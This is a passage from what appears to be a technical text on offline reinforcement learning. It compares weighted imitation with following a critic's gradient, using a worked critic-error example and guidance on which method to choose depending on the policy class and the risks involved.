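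A critic can be accurate enough for weighted imitation but useless for following its gradient. Suppose its estimates contain a sinusoidal error of ±0.1 that repeats every 0.2 units of action. At β = 3, this error changes an action's weight by a factor of at most e^0.3, or 1.35. But the slope of the error reaches 0.1 × 2π/0.2, or about 3.1, which is much larger than a true slope of 1. Following the gradient is more likely to work when the value changes smoothly with the action, as in many walking tasks, than when it depends on precise contact.

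The choice between the two methods can depend on the policy class alone. For a single Gaussian with many joints and diverse data, the averaging and sample-size problems both weaken the case for weighted imitation. For a flow policy, weighted training is simple and stable but can be too weak, while following the gradient requires a one-step policy or differentiation through the whole sampling chain. Label-based guidance is a serious alternative to both. Weighted imitation is the natural choice when actions are discrete or the critic only estimates V.

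When a bad action has serious consequences, it helps to consider how each method fails. Weighted imitation tends to stay too close to mediocre data, as with the slow laundry folder. A gradient method with too small a c can end up far from anything in the log. A weighted policy can also leave the data, as in the obstacle example and the test by Lin and colleagues, so the difference is one of degree. If a few safe trials are possible, it makes sense to train both policies from the same in-sample critic, which adds little computation, and run them. If no trials are possible and coverage is narrow, weighted imitation with a moderate β is usually the safer guess.
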